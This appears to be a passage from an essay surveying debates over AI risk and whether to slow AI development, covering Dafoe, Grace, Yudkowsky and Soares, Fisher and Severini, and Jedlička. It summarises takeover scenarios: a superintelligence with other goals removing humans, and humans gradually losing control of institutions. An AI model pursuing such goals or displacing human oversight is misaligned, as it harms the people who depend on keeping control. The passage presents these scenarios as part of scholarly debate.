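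The formula also leaves out what a laboratory can do besides win. It can publish safety research, show that a precaution is affordable, or ask for laws that bind everybody. Anthropic did some of this in autumn 2026, when it delayed a training run and called for limits on the whole industry. A critic can reply that a safety institute with no model to sell could do most of these things, though it could not have delayed a training run of its own.

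An adviser, unlike a founder, hardly speeds up a laboratory's work. Dafoe was already advising Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, when he left the research centre he had started at Oxford to work for them. He thought he could give better advice if he could see what decisions they faced. He also thought that a great deal depends in a crisis on who is present and what ideas they bring, and he wanted to strengthen leaders whose caution and judgement he trusted. Dafoe is a scholar of technological determinism, but putting this much weight on two or three people fits his view that individuals matter more the more closely one looks. He can believe that Hassabis can influence how AGI arrives without believing that Hassabis can decide whether it does.

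### The case for slowing down

In her 2022 essay, which also lists technologies that people have held back, Grace argues that her colleagues in AI safety had mostly dismissed slowing AI down without examining the idea. In her view, they were willing to attempt extremely difficult technical work on controlling a superintelligence but treated a little more coordination among people as hopeless.

She argued that AI could be slowed through many smaller steps, without a world government or a permanent ban. Researchers can decline to work on the most dangerous projects. Others can try to persuade funders and chipmakers, draw public attention to the danger, or find safer kinds of research for ambitious people to do. Each step might gain only a few months, but that could still be worthwhile because, in the formula above, every month of delay adds a month of preparation, whoever wins.

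Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race in the usual sense, since the winner may lose control of the weapon instead of getting to keep it. Her opponents can answer that a developer who expects to keep control will race anyway. In that case it would help to convince the developer that it might lose control, which Grace thought her colleagues had hardly tried to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky was once an enthusiast. Chalmers lists his 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021 and notes that Yudkowsky had since marked the article obsolete. The book's title makes a conditional claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of it. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of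 designing them part by part, that nobody knows how to give such a system the goals they want, and that a superintelligence with other goals would have both a reason and the ability to remove us.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far less certain that anyone will build superintelligence than that it would kill everyone if built. They want a treaty that would ban running more than a small number of advanced chips without monitoring and ban publishing research that makes AI training more efficient. Governments would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Like Kurzweil, they are hopeful because the nuclear war many people expected never came.

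The ban on efficiency research is their response to the falling number of chips needed. It is also the kind of broad relinquishment that Kurzweil thought only a totalitarian state could enforce, and threatening force against a nuclear power would be dangerous too. Whether the treaty is justified despite these problems depends mostly on their first claim. A reader who thinks extinction is nearly certain would accept almost any treaty, while one who puts the chance at 5 percent might prefer something closer to Grace's smaller steps.

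Slowing AI received little attention when Grace wrote about it. By the end of 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills on it and chief executives had written essays about it, which is some evidence that she was right that people had made little effort to do it.

### How much of the disagreement is technical?

Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that experts on AI disagree more about history than about computers. *Making AI Inevitable* divides these experts into "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and sceptics, who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but reach different conclusions, while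 strong sceptics think that nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead.

In their account, the camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much history a forecaster should use, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles that slow it. If new ideas come faster than new bottlenecks, growth accelerates towards a singularity. If both come at the same rate, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks come faster, technology stagnates.

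Their examples show how much a forecast depends on the curve the forecaster prefers. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would shoot up in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has argued with Kurzweil for years, fits S-curves instead. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but by the time of the study it was around 92 percent in the United States and still rising.

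Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak transformationalists have taken more from Kurzweil than they admit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's extrapolations and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences organised by the people running the surveys, so many of them may have absorbed Kurzweil's ideas. The worry is reasonable, but Fisher and Severini don't test it, and Kurzweil's influence on the respondents wouldn't by itself make their answers wrong.

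Their conclusion that the dispute is largely philosophical holds up only in part. Whether a pattern in the distant past is evidence about 2045 is still a question of method, which more data from AI laboratories won't settle. But some of the sceptics' other doubts were empirical. Fisher and Severini cite Acemoglu's argument that a system that learns from human behaviour won't outperform humans, and AI's results in mathematics have since refuted it.

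Their categories also have no obvious place for someone like Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to transform everything and wants governments to prevent it. By their definition, a strong transformationalist thinks that *continued* development will inevitably change society, but a person can believe that and still think development could stop.

At the end of their study, Fisher and Severini come closest to the question of stopping. They write that if AGI becomes inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They hope more doubt about its inevitability would give governments and companies room to make choices. That doubt would help if the competitors were in a stag hunt, but not if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

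Jedlička makes a related complaint about AI safety researchers themselves. He examines recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control as AI takes over jobs, culture and government, until institutions no longer need humans. He objects that in these scenarios every reaction makes things worse and hardly anyone fights back. One model he mentions explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He argues that real societies would produce protest movements and counter-movements, that some countries would adopt AI much faster than others, and that some people would resist simply because they felt pushed.

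He calls one possible result a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect advanced AI, perhaps before it exists. Fisher and Severini worry that this expectation will start a race, while Jedlička stresses the resistance it could provoke. Both reactions occurred in 2026. He doesn't estimate how strong these reactions would be, and resistance weakens his argument if the public blocks AI in one country while another presses ahead, because the competition Dafoe describes then favours the second country.

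### What divides them

Hardly any of these researchers treat Kurzweil's law as a reason to think that people couldn't stop developing advanced machine intelligence. Nearly all of them take Moravec's argument about competition seriously. This includes those who want a ban, since the treaty they propose would be unnecessary without competition. The researchers disagree about how likely rival governments are to make and keep an agreement, and about how much safety research can achieve before anyone builds the machines.

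Someone who has little faith in agreements but some in safety research has good reason to join a careful laboratory. Someone with the opposite view should campaign for a treaty, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. A person hopeful about both can reasonably do either, and one hopeful about neither has no good option, though even a small delay might help.

Researchers can't easily check either estimate. Nobody has yet tried a binding agreement on AI. Safety methods that work on today's models may fail on a system much more intelligent than its makers, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no one would get a second attempt.
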